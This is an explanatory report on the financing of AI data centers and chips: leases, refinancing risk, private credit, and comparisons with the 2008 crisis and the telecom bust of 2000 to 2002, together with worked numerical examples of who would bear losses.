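Anthropic's own sales are less concentrated. Nolan reports that its five largest customers brought in about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Tully counts 11,900 businesses that each pay it more than $100,000 a year. But nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that also compete with it.

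Google and Amazon are also shareholders in Anthropic, and both rent computing to it. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Broadcom's loans towards Anthropic's leases work in a similar way. In August 2026, Nvidia formed a partnership with Blackstone and five other financial firms, with the aim of raising $500 billion.

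A landlord can spend rent funded by a chip maker's investment like any other rent, but that funding can disappear at the same time as the tenant's other income. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company owes $10 billion of rent a year and has no other expenses. It gets $6 billion from customers and $4 billion from a chip maker that wants it to keep buying chips. If demand for AI falls by a third, the customers pay only $4 billion, and the chip maker, whose own sales are falling, stops investing. The company can then pay only 40 percent of its rent. If all $10 billion had come from customers, it could have paid 67 percent.

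Arun calls circular financing a flag but "not a red one yet", because suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. His main concern is that AI companies have made promises without the cash to keep them. Anthropic's share sale has since largely resolved that concern for Anthropic, but it still applies to OpenAI.

A lender can also judge a tenant by how much of its money comes from customers rather than investors. Anthropic does well on this test, and OpenAI does badly because it still depends on its investors.

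### When the building is late

A tenant normally starts paying when the landlord hands over a working building with enough electricity. In research from October 27, Moody's listed construction, the power supply, equipment testing and the tenant's own preparations as possible causes of delay. Any of them can postpone the rent and make a loan harder to refinance, according to EconoTimes. Moody's also warned that a finished building may still have no power or no paying users, and advised lenders to check whether a site is running and producing cash.

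Delay may also allow the tenant to cancel the lease. Leases on unbuilt data centers commonly include a deadline, after which the tenant can claim lower rent or cancel. Ares says its tenants have no right to terminate, but that may mean only that they can't leave early once they have moved in. A tenant is unlikely to have to pay 15 years' rent for a building the landlord never finished. Moody's doesn't estimate how many tenants could cancel, and landlords rarely publish their leases, so outsiders can't tell how common this right is.

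In the known cases, lenders' protection from construction delays varies widely. Hyperion's lenders can mostly ignore the construction schedule, because Meta will pay rent even if the buildings are late. Oracle's notice of force majeure showed that delays do matter to the banks behind Project Jupiter.

Whether a tenant wants to cancel also depends on the market. While computing is scarce, a tenant will usually wait for a late building because it has no better option. In a glut, the tenant can use the delay to cancel a lease whose rent has become too high. So the right to cancel may look harmless in 2026 but cost lenders a great deal in 2028.

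This weakens Gray's argument about scarcity. Permit bans and turbine shortages make finished data centers more valuable, but they also make unfinished ones more likely to be late. A lender to a data center that is already running gains from this scarcity, whereas a construction lender gains only if its own project gets its permits and power. Lenders have noticed the difference. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) lists opposition to new sites among the reasons financing has become harder.

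### Loans that fall due before the rent has repaid them

A 15-year lease can fully protect a 15-year loan that the owner repays in steady installments. Many data center loans are much shorter, and some are interest-only, which means the owner repays none of the original sum until the end. The owner then has to refinance.

A good building can get into financial trouble even if its tenant pays every bill on time. Suppose it has a $1 billion interest-only loan at 6 percent, which costs $60 million a year, and the rent after running costs is $90 million a year, or 1.5 times the interest. When the loan falls due after five years, the owner can refinance it only at 9 percent. The interest rises to $90 million a year, which leaves no rent for repairs or loan repayments.

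A new lender would probably refuse to lend the full $1 billion on those terms. The last column of the table shows the most it would lend if it wanted the rent to be at least 1.35 times the interest. CoreWeave's May loan uses the same ratio, but its test counts repayments as well as interest.

| Interest rate on the new loan | Yearly interest on $1 billion | Rent divided by interest | Largest new loan at a ratio of 1.35 |
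|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $60 million | 1.50 | $1,111 million |
| 7% | $70 million | 1.29 | $952 million |
| 8% | $80 million | 1.13 | $833 million |
| 9% | $90 million | 1.00 | $741 million |

At 9 percent, the owner has to find $259 million elsewhere. If it can't, the old lender can extend the loan or take the building.

Yearly rent increases and loan repayments, both ordinary terms, would have prevented most of the damage. If the rent rose by 3 percent a year, it would reach $104 million after five years, and the new lender would offer about $859 million. If the owner also used the $30 million it had left over each year to pay down the loan, it would owe no more than about $831 million and could refinance all of it. Things would be worse if the building opened a year late and the lender added the unpaid interest to the loan. The debt would then be $1.06 billion, and the interest at 9 percent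 would be more than the original rent.

A jump from 6 to 9 percent would take more than the 2026 rise in Treasury yields. The ten-year yield rose from 4.19 percent on January 2 to 5.29 percent on September 30, according to *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That alone would take a 6 percent loan to about 7.1 percent, close to what QTS paid in August. To reach 9 percent, lenders would also have to add about two points for risk. That would be a severe change for a building leased to a hyperscaler, but not an unusual one for a building with a weaker tenant, since the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose by more than five points in four months.

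Moody's expects refinancing risk to matter most from 2027 to 2029, when a large volume of loans falls due. The forecast covers loans across many industries, so data center owners will compete for new money with software companies, hospitals and other borrowers.

A long lease protects the owner from a fall in rents, but it can make refinancing harder because it also keeps the owner from benefiting when rents rise. Digital Realty, a large data center landlord, recently renewed some of its biggest leases at rents 66.7 percent higher, Global Data Center Hub reports. An owner whose lease is about to expire can therefore pass on higher interest costs and still have money left over, but an owner with ten years left on an old lease can't.

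For the lender, though, a failed refinancing is much less serious than a failed tenant. If the lender in the example takes the building, it gets $90 million a year, a 9 percent return on its $1 billion loan, for as long as the lease lasts. It has to wait for its money and might sell the building for somewhat less than $1 billion, but it probably won't lose much, while the owner could lose its whole stake.

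If the lease is also about to end, the lender needs a new tenant, so it matters whether computing is still scarce. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rents had risen for most of 2026, so this may be a brief dip, but it shows that a shortage can ease well within the term of a five-year loan.

Arun is less worried about refinancing than he was in 2025, because the largest deals, such as Hyperion, now avoid it by using longer-term debt. By February 2026, the Hyperion bonds were trading at about 107 percent of face value, so investors weren't very worried about being repaid. But longer-term debt is available mainly to developers backed by a hyperscaler, and other borrowers still have to refinance.

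### Which loans does the defense cover?

Long leases and strong tenants protect lenders best when the building is finished, the tenant is a hyperscaler, and the rent repays the whole debt before the lease ends. A chip loan is similarly well protected if Meta's payments will repay it in time, even if the borrower is CoreWeave. A guarantee can replace a long lease, as it does at Hyperion. In all these cases the lender takes much the same risk as if it had lent to the hyperscaler directly.

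Long leases and strong tenants protect lenders less well on interest-only loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, and on construction loans unless the tenant has agreed to pay for a late building. A strong tenant makes a large loss unlikely, but the lender may have to wait years for its money or accept a lower rate.

Lenders get much less protection when the rent comes from OpenAI, or when the customer can cancel at short notice. Anthropic falls in between because it can probably pay for the next few years, which covers much of a five-year chip loan but only a small part of a 20-year lease. Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds get almost none of this protection, because other lenders have the first claim on the best contracts.

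The weaker kinds of loan may become more common. Michael Arougheti, chief executive of Ares, told investors in October that AI would need more than $5 trillion through 2030. He described a shift away from equity and investment-grade debt towards private credit and leveraged loans, which go to companies that already owe a lot.

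## Does AI debt resemble the debt behind the 2008 crisis?

Some AI loans will probably go bad, but lenders lose money on bad loans every year without causing a financial crisis. Mortgage losses became a crisis in 2008 because they fell on banks that had very little capital and had to borrow again every day. AI debt resembles that mortgage debt in some ways, especially in how hard it is to see who is exposed, but most of its lenders are much less fragile.

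### How the 2008 crisis worked

The main official account of the 2008 crisis comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2009. It starts with mortgages that many borrowers could repay only if house prices kept rising. In 2005 and 2006, nearly one in ten mortgage borrowers took a loan that let them pay so little each month that their debt grew. Lenders had little reason to turn weak borrowers away, because they sold many of the loans to banks.

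The banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds in tranches, as data center owners do with leases. The safest tranches sold easily. Banks gathered the less popular ones from many pools into a new pool, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. Rating agencies gave most of the new bonds their top grade because they thought mortgages in different parts of the country were unlikely to default at the same time.

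Suppose 100 mortgage pools each have a middle tranche that absorbs losses between 5 and 10 percent of the pool, and a bank puts all 100 middle tranches into a CDO. If only five pools lose 10 percent, the CDO loses 5 percent of its value, which its junior investors absorb. If all 100 pools lose 10 percent, the entire CDO is worthless, including its top-rated bonds.

Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, added to the losses. The insurer AIG promised to pay if mortgage bonds failed, and built up a $79 billion exposure that its senior managers didn't understand. Banks also sold "synthetic" securities, which contained no mortgages but gained or lost value depending on how certain mortgages performed, so several investors could lose money on the same house.

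The banks kept a lot of this risk themselves. Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn that the firm held $55 billion of supposedly "super-safe" mortgage securities. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which banks had the losses, so lenders pulled back from any bank that might have them. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers in September, and the government rescued AIG the day after Lehman failed. Healthy businesses then struggled to borrow as well. By the commission's count, American households lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth.

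Four of the ten commissioners disagreed with the majority about what caused the crisis, but three of those four also listed thin capital and short-term borrowing among the causes.

In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson said publicly that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. They were wrong, even though they could ask any large American bank what it owned. The commission concluded that regulators "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated".

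### Why a 3.3 percent fall could ruin a bank

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which is what remains of its assets after subtracting its debts. Take a bank with $30 of assets for each $1 of capital. It owes the other $29. If the assets fall in value to $29, the bank still owes $29 and its capital is gone:

fall that wipes out the bank = capital ÷ assets = 1 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3%

Some real firms had even less protection. By one measure, the five largest American investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for each $1 of capital in 2007, so a 2.5 percent fall in the value of those assets could have ruined them. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, which quotes the commission's figures, also reports that Citigroup's ratio of assets to capital rose from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 in 2007. The ratio at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reached 75 to 1, including the loans they guaranteed,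 according to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*.

Even a small fall in asset prices can force a bank to sell a large share of its assets. If the assets in the example lose 1 percent, they are worth $29.70 and the capital shrinks to $0.70. To get back to 30 to 1, the bank has to cut its assets to $21 by selling 29 percent of them. If many banks do this at once, prices fall again and they all have to sell more.

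Because the banks borrowed overnight, they had no time to sell assets in an orderly way. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it borrowed as much as $70 billion overnight, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. If the overnight lenders had all refused to renew their loans and Bear Stearns could sell assets only at 15 percent below their value, it would have had to sell about $82 billion of assets to raise $70 billion. The loss of about $12 billion would have used up all its capital, even if every mortgage borrower had later paid in full.

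### Blackstone's "nothing like 2008" statement

Blackstone made its own comparison with 2008 in *Private Credit* (2026), a note dated March 31, which stated that "Today's market looks nothing like 2008". At the time, individual investors were pulling money out of private credit funds, and some funds had limited withdrawals. The investors' main worry was loans to software companies. The trade press reported the note in early April, for example in Alternative Credit Investor's *Blackstone says today's private credit is 'nothing like 2008'*.

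According to Blackstone, banks before the crisis were leveraged 25 to 40 times and relied on deposits and other short-term money, and the mortgages behind their bonds covered more than 90 percent of the home's price. Blackstone contrasted these banks with business development companies (BDCs), the regulated funds through which most individuals invest in private credit. A typical BDC borrows less than $1 for every $1 its investors put in. It lends companies about 40 percent of what they are worth and doesn't depend on overnight money.

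Blackstone is right about the most important difference. A fund with $1 of borrowed money and $1 from investors holds $2 of loans. Those loans would have to lose half their value before the fund was unable to repay its own lenders. If the loans lost 1 percent, the fund could restore its original ratio by selling about 1 percent of them, compared with 29 percent for the bank.

But Blackstone exaggerates when it calls today's direct lending "30x less levered". The figure of 30 for investment banks is normally assets divided by capital, while BDCs report debt divided by capital. On the banks' measure, a BDC that borrows $1 for each $1 of capital has leverage of 2, so the banks were about 15 times as leveraged.

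The figures also leave out AI. A footnote limits them to a "typical direct lending vehicle", meaning a fund that lends to ordinary companies, and the note doesn't discuss data center debt. Debt paid for more than 90 percent of Meta's Hyperion campus and, reportedly, nearly all of Anthropic's $63 billion chip deal. In this respect, AI deals look more like the subprime mortgages in Blackstone's comparison than like its 40 percent loans. Guarantees from Meta and Broadcom make up for much of the missing equity cushion, but Broadcom's doesn't cover the subordinated debt that Blackstone's funds are buying.

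A fund can also take on more risk without borrowing more, by buying junior debt. In the October deal, junior lenders are providing about $18 billion of the roughly $61.5 billion of debt. If lenders lost $9 billion in total, or about 15 percent, the junior lenders would bear all of it and lose half their money. That would wipe out the investors' capital in a fund that had borrowed $1 for each $1 of capital and bought only this debt. A diversified fund would be much safer, and even a 15 percent cushion is more than four times the bank's 3.3 percent.

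Gray, Blackstone's president, gave clients the same defense of what he called a "lowly leveraged asset class". He then said Blackstone was trying to become the world's biggest investor in AI infrastructure. If private credit moves from 40 percent loans into data centers and chips, figures based on the older loans will apply to less and less of it.

### Comparing AI debt with each link

| Link | Before 2008 | AI debt in late 2026 | Is it present? |
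|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the economy | Subprime mortgages equal to 10.9% of US output | Probably below 8%, but growing fast | Partly |
| Weak borrowers | Many households that could pay only if house prices rose | Mostly profitable technology companies, with some large exceptions | Partly |
| Lenders with little capital | Up to $40 of assets per $1 of capital | About $2 in a typical private credit fund, more than $10 in banks | Mostly absent |
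| Short-term funding | Tens of billions borrowed overnight by a single firm | Mostly long-term money | Mostly absent |
| Repackaging and insurance | Pools of pools, insured through derivatives | Pools of leases, with guarantees from suppliers and tenants | Partly |
| Hidden exposure | Off-balance-sheet companies and private derivatives | Off-balance-sheet leases, guarantees and private loans | Yes |

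*Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) study, compares private credit with subprime mortgages. American private credit of all kinds came to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7 percent of GDP. Subprime mortgages came to $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9 percent of GDP in what was then a smaller economy, according to *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* (2026), a report on the study in the Catalan newspaper Ara.

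Only a small part of private credit goes to AI. Wallstreetcn's *本轮AI狂潮* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The bank estimated that large private credit firms had lent AI companies just over $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of their loans. Bonds make the total much larger. Bonds and private loans together would come to about $2.4 trillion, or 8 percent of American output, if companies had borrowed as much in both 2024 and 2025 as the Federal Reserve counted for 2026, and had repaid none of their debt since the start of 2023. The true figure is probably lower, because by Morgan Stanley's count companies borrowed less than half as much in 2025 as in 2026. At the current pace, though, AI debt could match subprime's share of the economy within a few years.

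The size of the losses matters less than whether the investors who bear them had borrowed. The panic of 2008 began with losses of hundreds of billions of dollars on mortgages and mortgage bonds. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November 2026, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026), yet there was no run on the banks. Most shareholders had bought with their own money, so falling prices made them poorer but didn't leave them with debts they couldn't repay.

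AI borrowers are generally stronger than subprime households. Meta and Microsoft can pay their rent from other businesses. But CoreWeave and OpenAI need investors to keep supplying money, as many subprime borrowers needed lenders to keep refinancing their loans. Some of the safer deals also have thin margins. Schmedders cites a calculation by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that Hyperion has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 of debt payments, so an 11 percent shortfall in cash would use up the margin. Because Meta has agreed to a fixed rent, this would matter mainly if Meta left or failed to pay.

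AI debt seems to resemble the debt behind the 2008 crisis least in its use of short-term funding. Chicago Booth points out that nobody in private credit can demand repayment overnight, so losses reach investors over several quarters rather than days. The ECB also considers most of the funding long-term. This is broadly right, although many funds for individuals let investors withdraw some money each quarter. Blackstone says its property fund, BREIT, had "substantially" repaid departing investors within four months during an earlier rush of withdrawals. A footnote defines that as about 80 percent of the original request, for investors who kept applying every month. Limits on withdrawals protect a fund from having to sell its assets cheaply, but a fund paying out cash every month has little left for new loans.

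AI borrowers can therefore still run out of lenders, but usually only when a loan falls due or they need money to build. A refinancing shortage from 2027 to 2029 could ruin many data center owners, but probably slowly enough to give lenders time to extend loans and governments time to see what was happening, which Bear Stearns's lenders and regulators did not have.

Banks have more capital than in 2007, but they still have more than $10 of assets for each $1 of capital, according to RealClearPolicy's *Private Credit* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the industry. If the assets of a bank with that ratio lost just under 10 percent of their value, its capital would be wiped out. AI debt would be much more dangerous if a lot of it ended up in banks.

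### Pools, guarantees and a shared customer

AI lenders pool leases and sell tranches of the pool, much as banks did with mortgages before 2008. There is little sign so far of the next step, in which banks repackaged the weaker tranches into CDOs and sold those as safe. Investors in a data center securitization can usually find out which buildings and tenants they depend on, whereas nobody buying a CDO could check the thousands of mortgages beneath its tranches.

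But investors can still mistake several deals with the same customer for a diversified portfolio. Separate SPVs sold the bonds for Meta's Hyperion and El Paso data centers, but S&P gave both SPVs' debt a negative outlook when it gave Meta one. "Different deals, same customer", Schmedders writes. A fund that owned both bonds would be relying on Meta twice, just as the CDO in the example relied on house prices 100 times. Schmedders adds that investors could lose money even if Meta didn't default. If Meta only cut its plans, investors might mark down several investments at once and become less willing to lend for other projects.

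Guarantees such as Broadcom's and Meta's serve the same purpose as AIG's insurance did before 2008. Nvidia has similarly promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032. As with AIG, a single slump could trigger many of these promises and weaken the companies that made them. But the payment terms are much less strict. AIG had to hand over billions in cash as soon as mortgage bonds fell in price or its own credit rating dropped, before most of the losses had happened. Broadcom doesn't have to pay on the October deal until Anthropic has defaulted and the chips have sold for too little.

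### Do SPVs and computing leases hide debt as banks did?

Critics' strongest argument against AI debt is that some of it is hidden. In November, six ECB economists listed five resemblances to 2008: companies keep debt-like promises off their balance sheets, suppliers finance their own customers, investors may not trust credit ratings, loans can last longer than the assets they pay for, and borrowing is growing outside the banks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, compares the list with events from the earlier crisis. By the ECB's count, eight companies, including Meta, Broadcom and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026.

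The closest precedent is Citigroup, which had set up separate companies, called structured investment vehicles, to hold mortgage bonds and other assets off its balance sheet. In December 2007 it had to take on their $49 billion of assets to prevent rating downgrades and rushed sales. Investors who had read only its balance sheet then discovered that it was responsible for far more than they thought. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article, cites Hyperion as evidence that the AI industry has forgotten this lesson.

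Hyperion resembles Citigroup's vehicles because Meta keeps most of the risk while another company owes the debt. But Citigroup's vehicles relied heavily on short-term debt, so when buyers stopped renewing it, Citigroup had to act within months. Hyperion's bonds mature in 2049, and the bondholders can't demand early repayment just because they are worried. The ECB expects a much slower process, in which disappointing profits would cause AI debts to "gradually be recognised on balance sheets".

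AI companies also disclose more than the banks did. Anyone who reads Meta's accounts can find its maximum loss on Hyperion, and the Federal Reserve and ECB could compile their totals largely because companies publish these commitments. It is harder to find out who holds the loans that depend on Meta's commitments, because private lenders publish their holdings in varying detail and some have resold parts of their loans. In 2008, lenders panicked because they did not know who held the bad debt.

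New securities could widen it. Owners of data centers and chips can sell bonds that they repay from computing leases, like the bonds planned for Anthropic's chips. After 2008, Congress required firms that create asset-backed securities to keep some of the risk, generally 5 percent, so that they would lose money if they packaged bad loans. In July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, whether this rule applied to data center securitizations. Six days later the staff agreed with Latham that it didn't.

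Latham argued that a data center isn't the kind of financial asset the rule covers. A mortgage ends once the borrower has repaid it, but a data center still exists after its owner has repaid the bondholders, and it may be worth more than before. Stan (2026), in *Data centre securitisation*, finds the reasoning consistent but notes that the letter has no legal force. The argument would be harder to make for chips, which could be nearly worthless by the time a long bond is repaid.

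The firm behind a $1 billion securitization no longer has to keep $50 million of the risk. This might not change much if the owner has a large stake in the building, since it would take the first losses anyway. But lawyers say owners can now put in less of their own money, and the rule existed for deals where they do. In *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*, Almazora (2026) expects the change to speed up sales of these bonds. The change removes one of the protections that Congress added because of subprime lending, but it doesn't recreate that system, in which lenders could profit from loans they expected to fail.

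### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

The telecom bust may be a better guide to what would happen if AI borrowers failed. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable, correctly expecting internet traffic to grow quickly. But engineers found ways to send many more signals through each strand, so the companies soon had far more capacity than they could sell. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent their customers money to buy equipment, much as Broadcom is now lending to Anthropic, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

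Global Crossing was one of the best-known failures. *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, an investment newsletter (Sharp, 2026), recounts how the company, founded in 1997, built a network across 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded", but the company filed for bankruptcy 221 days later. CoreWeave used similar words in December 2026 about its contracts through 2027. CoreWeave has far more signed business than Global Crossing had, but the reliability of such a statement still depends on the company's forecasts of its costs and its customers' payments.

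WorldCom, a larger telecom company that had also committed a huge accounting fraud, went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt. Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, stresses that lenders were ahead of shareholders in the queue for whatever was left. That gave them some protection, but bondholders still lost most of their money, recovering about 36 cents on the dollar.

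These losses didn't cause a banking collapse. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds held much of the debt, and most of them hadn't used overnight loans to buy it. Banks lost money too, but telecom loans were a small enough part of their business that depositors and other lenders had no reason to pull their money out. The United States had a fairly mild recession in 2001. The telecom bust had weak borrowers, overbuilding and suppliers that financed their customers, but it lacked the thinly capitalized lenders that made 2008 so destructive. AI debt currently resembles telecom debt in both respects.

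Some important differences favor AI lenders. Much of the fiber was unused when the telecom companies failed, while AI chips were mostly in demand throughout 2026. Hyperscalers can also pay for data centers they don't need, which few of the new telecom companies could have done.

Other differences make AI debt riskier. Fiber can last for decades, so buyers who waited until after the telecom crash got a bargain. Nandlall (2026) writes in *What will an AI crash look like?* that a crash could similarly leave cheap assets for utilities and infrastructure funds. That is plausible for buildings and power connections, but chips may be obsolete before demand recovers. Lenders with only chips as security could therefore recover less than WorldCom's bondholders did.

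The AI boom is also much larger than the internet and telecom boom. Investment in AI is 3.6 percent of American output, while internet and telecom investment peaked at 1.1 percent, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. If AI investment fell by half, the direct loss of spending would be 1.8 percent of output, more than all internet and telecom investment at its peak. Lower chip imports would absorb part of the fall, but it could still cause a recession even if no banks failed.

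Governments may find it harder to soften such a slump than they did in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent within a year. In late 2026 the major central banks were raising rates because energy costs had pushed up inflation, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). They could cut rates if AI investment collapsed, but less easily while prices were rising quickly.

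Loudoun County in Virginia, which the housing crash hit hard, is already preparing for a slump. Data centers now provide more than 40 percent of its tax revenue, about $1.2 billion a year. Wallstreetcn reports that the county has set aside $120 million, about five weeks of that income, in case it falls.

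## Who would bear the losses, and could they spread?

If many AI borrowers failed, most of the first losses would fall on private credit funds, and therefore on the pension plans, insurers and individuals who invest in them. Banks are better protected. The accompanying slump in share prices and construction would probably hurt far more people than the bad loans.

### Who holds the debt?

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, has estimated how much AI debt there is of each kind and who holds it.

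| Kind of debt | Amount | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers and pension funds |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | $250 billion | Banks, mostly as senior lenders, and private lenders |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Funds that invest for pension plans, endowments, insurers and individuals |
| Securitizations and infrastructure bonds | $60 billion | Insurers and pension funds, mostly in senior tranches |
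| Neoclouds' loans against chips and other assets | $35 billion | Private credit funds and banks |

Hepp's total of about $1.07 trillion is already out of date, because he counted before Anthropic's $63 billion deal in October. By then the Federal Reserve put outstanding public debt for advanced computing alone at more than $1.1 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, since nobody publishes a total.

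Hepp calculates that if AI-related shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion in a severe slump, lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6 to 13 percent of the debt in the table. The hyperscalers would probably keep paying, so nearly all of the loss would fall on the other $545 billion of debt, which would lose 11 to 26 percent. Junior lenders would lose a much larger share. Hepp offers the fall in share prices as an illustration and doesn't say how likely it is.

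His main finding is that the lenders who lose money first are mostly outside the banking system. The Federal Reserve found much the same. Lichtenberg reports that the riskier slices of data center debt belong to junk-bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private debt funds.

### Which holders could be forced to sell?

Losses on AI debt would depend partly on whether its holders can wait for repayment. Investors who can wait lose money only if the borrower doesn't pay, but those who have to sell must accept whatever price is on offer, and their sales lower the price of similar debt that other people own.

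Life insurers can usually hold long-term debt without being forced to sell it, because they buy it to match the annuities they sell, which pay a retired person an income for decades. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made this point to Mallaby and Patterson in August, saying he was much less worried about a systemic crisis than he would be if banks were funding data centers with overnight money. The argument is mostly right, though Apollo has a financial interest in it because it owns an insurer and led the June chip deal for Anthropic.

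Annuities don't always lock in customers' money, because many can be cashed in early for a fee. In 1991 customers of Executive Life, a Californian insurer that had bought huge amounts of junk bonds, rushed to cash in theirs, and the state took over the company. Insurers also have less capital relative to their assets than private credit funds do. 樊 (2026) notes in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, that borrowing by the largest life insurers remained high by historical standards.

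Credit ratings are another weak point. Regulators set an insurer's capital requirement partly based on the ratings of its bonds. If a rating is too generous, the insurer has too little capital, and a later downgrade forces it to raise more or sell the bond. Lucas (2026) reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state insurance regulators, has started to question the ratings on data center debt.

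If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its customers. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that this amounts to a bailout arranged in advance, because investment firms can place bad loans with insurers they own and leave the states to cover the claims. The funds raise money by charging the surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct the charge from their taxes, so taxpayers could pay part of the bill. But the funds usually cover an annuity only up to a limit, often $250,000, so some customers would lose money too.

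Pension funds are even less exposed to sudden withdrawals, since their members can't ask for 30 years of pension at once. They can still be forced to sell if they borrow. In 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds had to sell them quickly when prices fell, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy. A pension fund that lost money on a data center loan but hadn't borrowed would have years to make up the loss, most likely with larger contributions from employers or, for public workers, from taxpayers.

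Bond funds are the most likely to sell in a hurry, because their investors can usually withdraw money on any day. Some funds also have to track an index. Mallaby says Oracle is becoming the largest nonfinancial borrower in the investment-grade bond index, and S&P rates it only one step above junk. A company usually loses its place in that index when two of the three main agencies rate it junk. If that happened to Oracle, funds that track the index would have to sell its bonds, even if it was still paying its bills on time. The buyers would come mainly from the junk-bond market, which is much smaller.

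### Withdrawal limits at BCRED and Blue Owl

Most private credit funds for individuals limit withdrawals to about 5 percent of fund shares a quarter because their loans are hard to sell quickly.

In the first quarter of 2026, investors asked to withdraw nearly 8 percent of BCRED, Blackstone's main credit fund for individuals. Blackstone met all the requests by raising its limit on withdrawals from 5 to 7 percent and covering the rest with about $400 million from the firm and its staff. Blue Owl received requests for about 22 percent of its main credit fund for individuals and about 41 percent of a smaller fund that lends to technology companies, but kept to the 5 percent limit in both. Earlier in the year, it had stopped regular withdrawals from an older fund and sold loans to return some of the money.

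Without a limit on withdrawals, the investors who left first could profit at the expense of those who stayed. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and values them at $10 each, but its loans have gone bad and are worth only $900 in total. If half the investors leave at $10 a share, they take $500, and the other half are left with $8 a share. If only 5 percent can leave, they take $50 and everyone else still has about $8.95 a share, which removes most of the reason to rush out.

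But it also traps people. If the owners of 41 percent of a fund's shares want to leave, nobody new joins, and the fund buys back 5 percent of the remaining shares each quarter, the last of them gets out after more than two and a half years. At 22 percent, it takes about 15 months. The real wait may be shorter, since some people ask to sell more shares than they want to, expecting the fund to buy only some of them. Anyone who needs the money for a house or retirement still has to wait, and bears any further losses in the meantime.

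These investors worried that AI might put software companies out of business. Those companies had borrowed more than $500 billion from private credit funds by the end of 2025, according to Chicago Booth. That is two and a half times Hepp's estimate for AI infrastructure. A fund that has lent to both kinds of company is unlikely to lose heavily on both at once, because fast adoption of AI would hurt software companies but fill data centers, and slow adoption would do the reverse. Slok sees dangers for lenders either way, though, so such a fund can't expect to avoid losses altogether.

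樊 reports that BDCs were still limiting withdrawals in November and paying out more than they took in, which leaves less for AI loans in 2027.

### How banks depend on private credit funds

Banks lend to private credit funds, which use the money to make more loans. The funds' investors absorb losses first, so the banks are well protected at the start.

The protection shrinks when investors leave. Suppose a fund owns $2 billion of loans, funded half by investors and half by a bank. It has no new investors, and each quarter it borrows from the bank to pay out 5 percent of its investors' remaining money. After a year it owes the bank $1.19 billion, and the investors have $0.81 billion left. If the loans then lose 10 percent of their value, the investors have $0.61 billion, and the fund has borrowed $1.93 for each $1 of theirs. American law stops a BDC from borrowing more once that figure reaches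 $2. The fund would soon have to sell loans or stop paying withdrawals. The bank would still be safe, because it is owed $1.19 billion against loans worth $1.8 billion, but it would have lent more to the fund as the fund weakened.

The Federal Reserve found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and funds involved in AI financing. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says this covers large technology companies, data center developers, SPVs, private credit funds and electricity companies. Only part of the total depends on AI making money, because it counts a loan to Microsoft, or to a fund that lends mostly to dentists and plumbing firms.

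Suppose the banks lost 10 percent of it anyway, or $100 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital after hypothetical losses of more than $550 billion. So banks could probably absorb a $100 billion loss, unless a deep recession caused heavy losses on their other loans at the same time.

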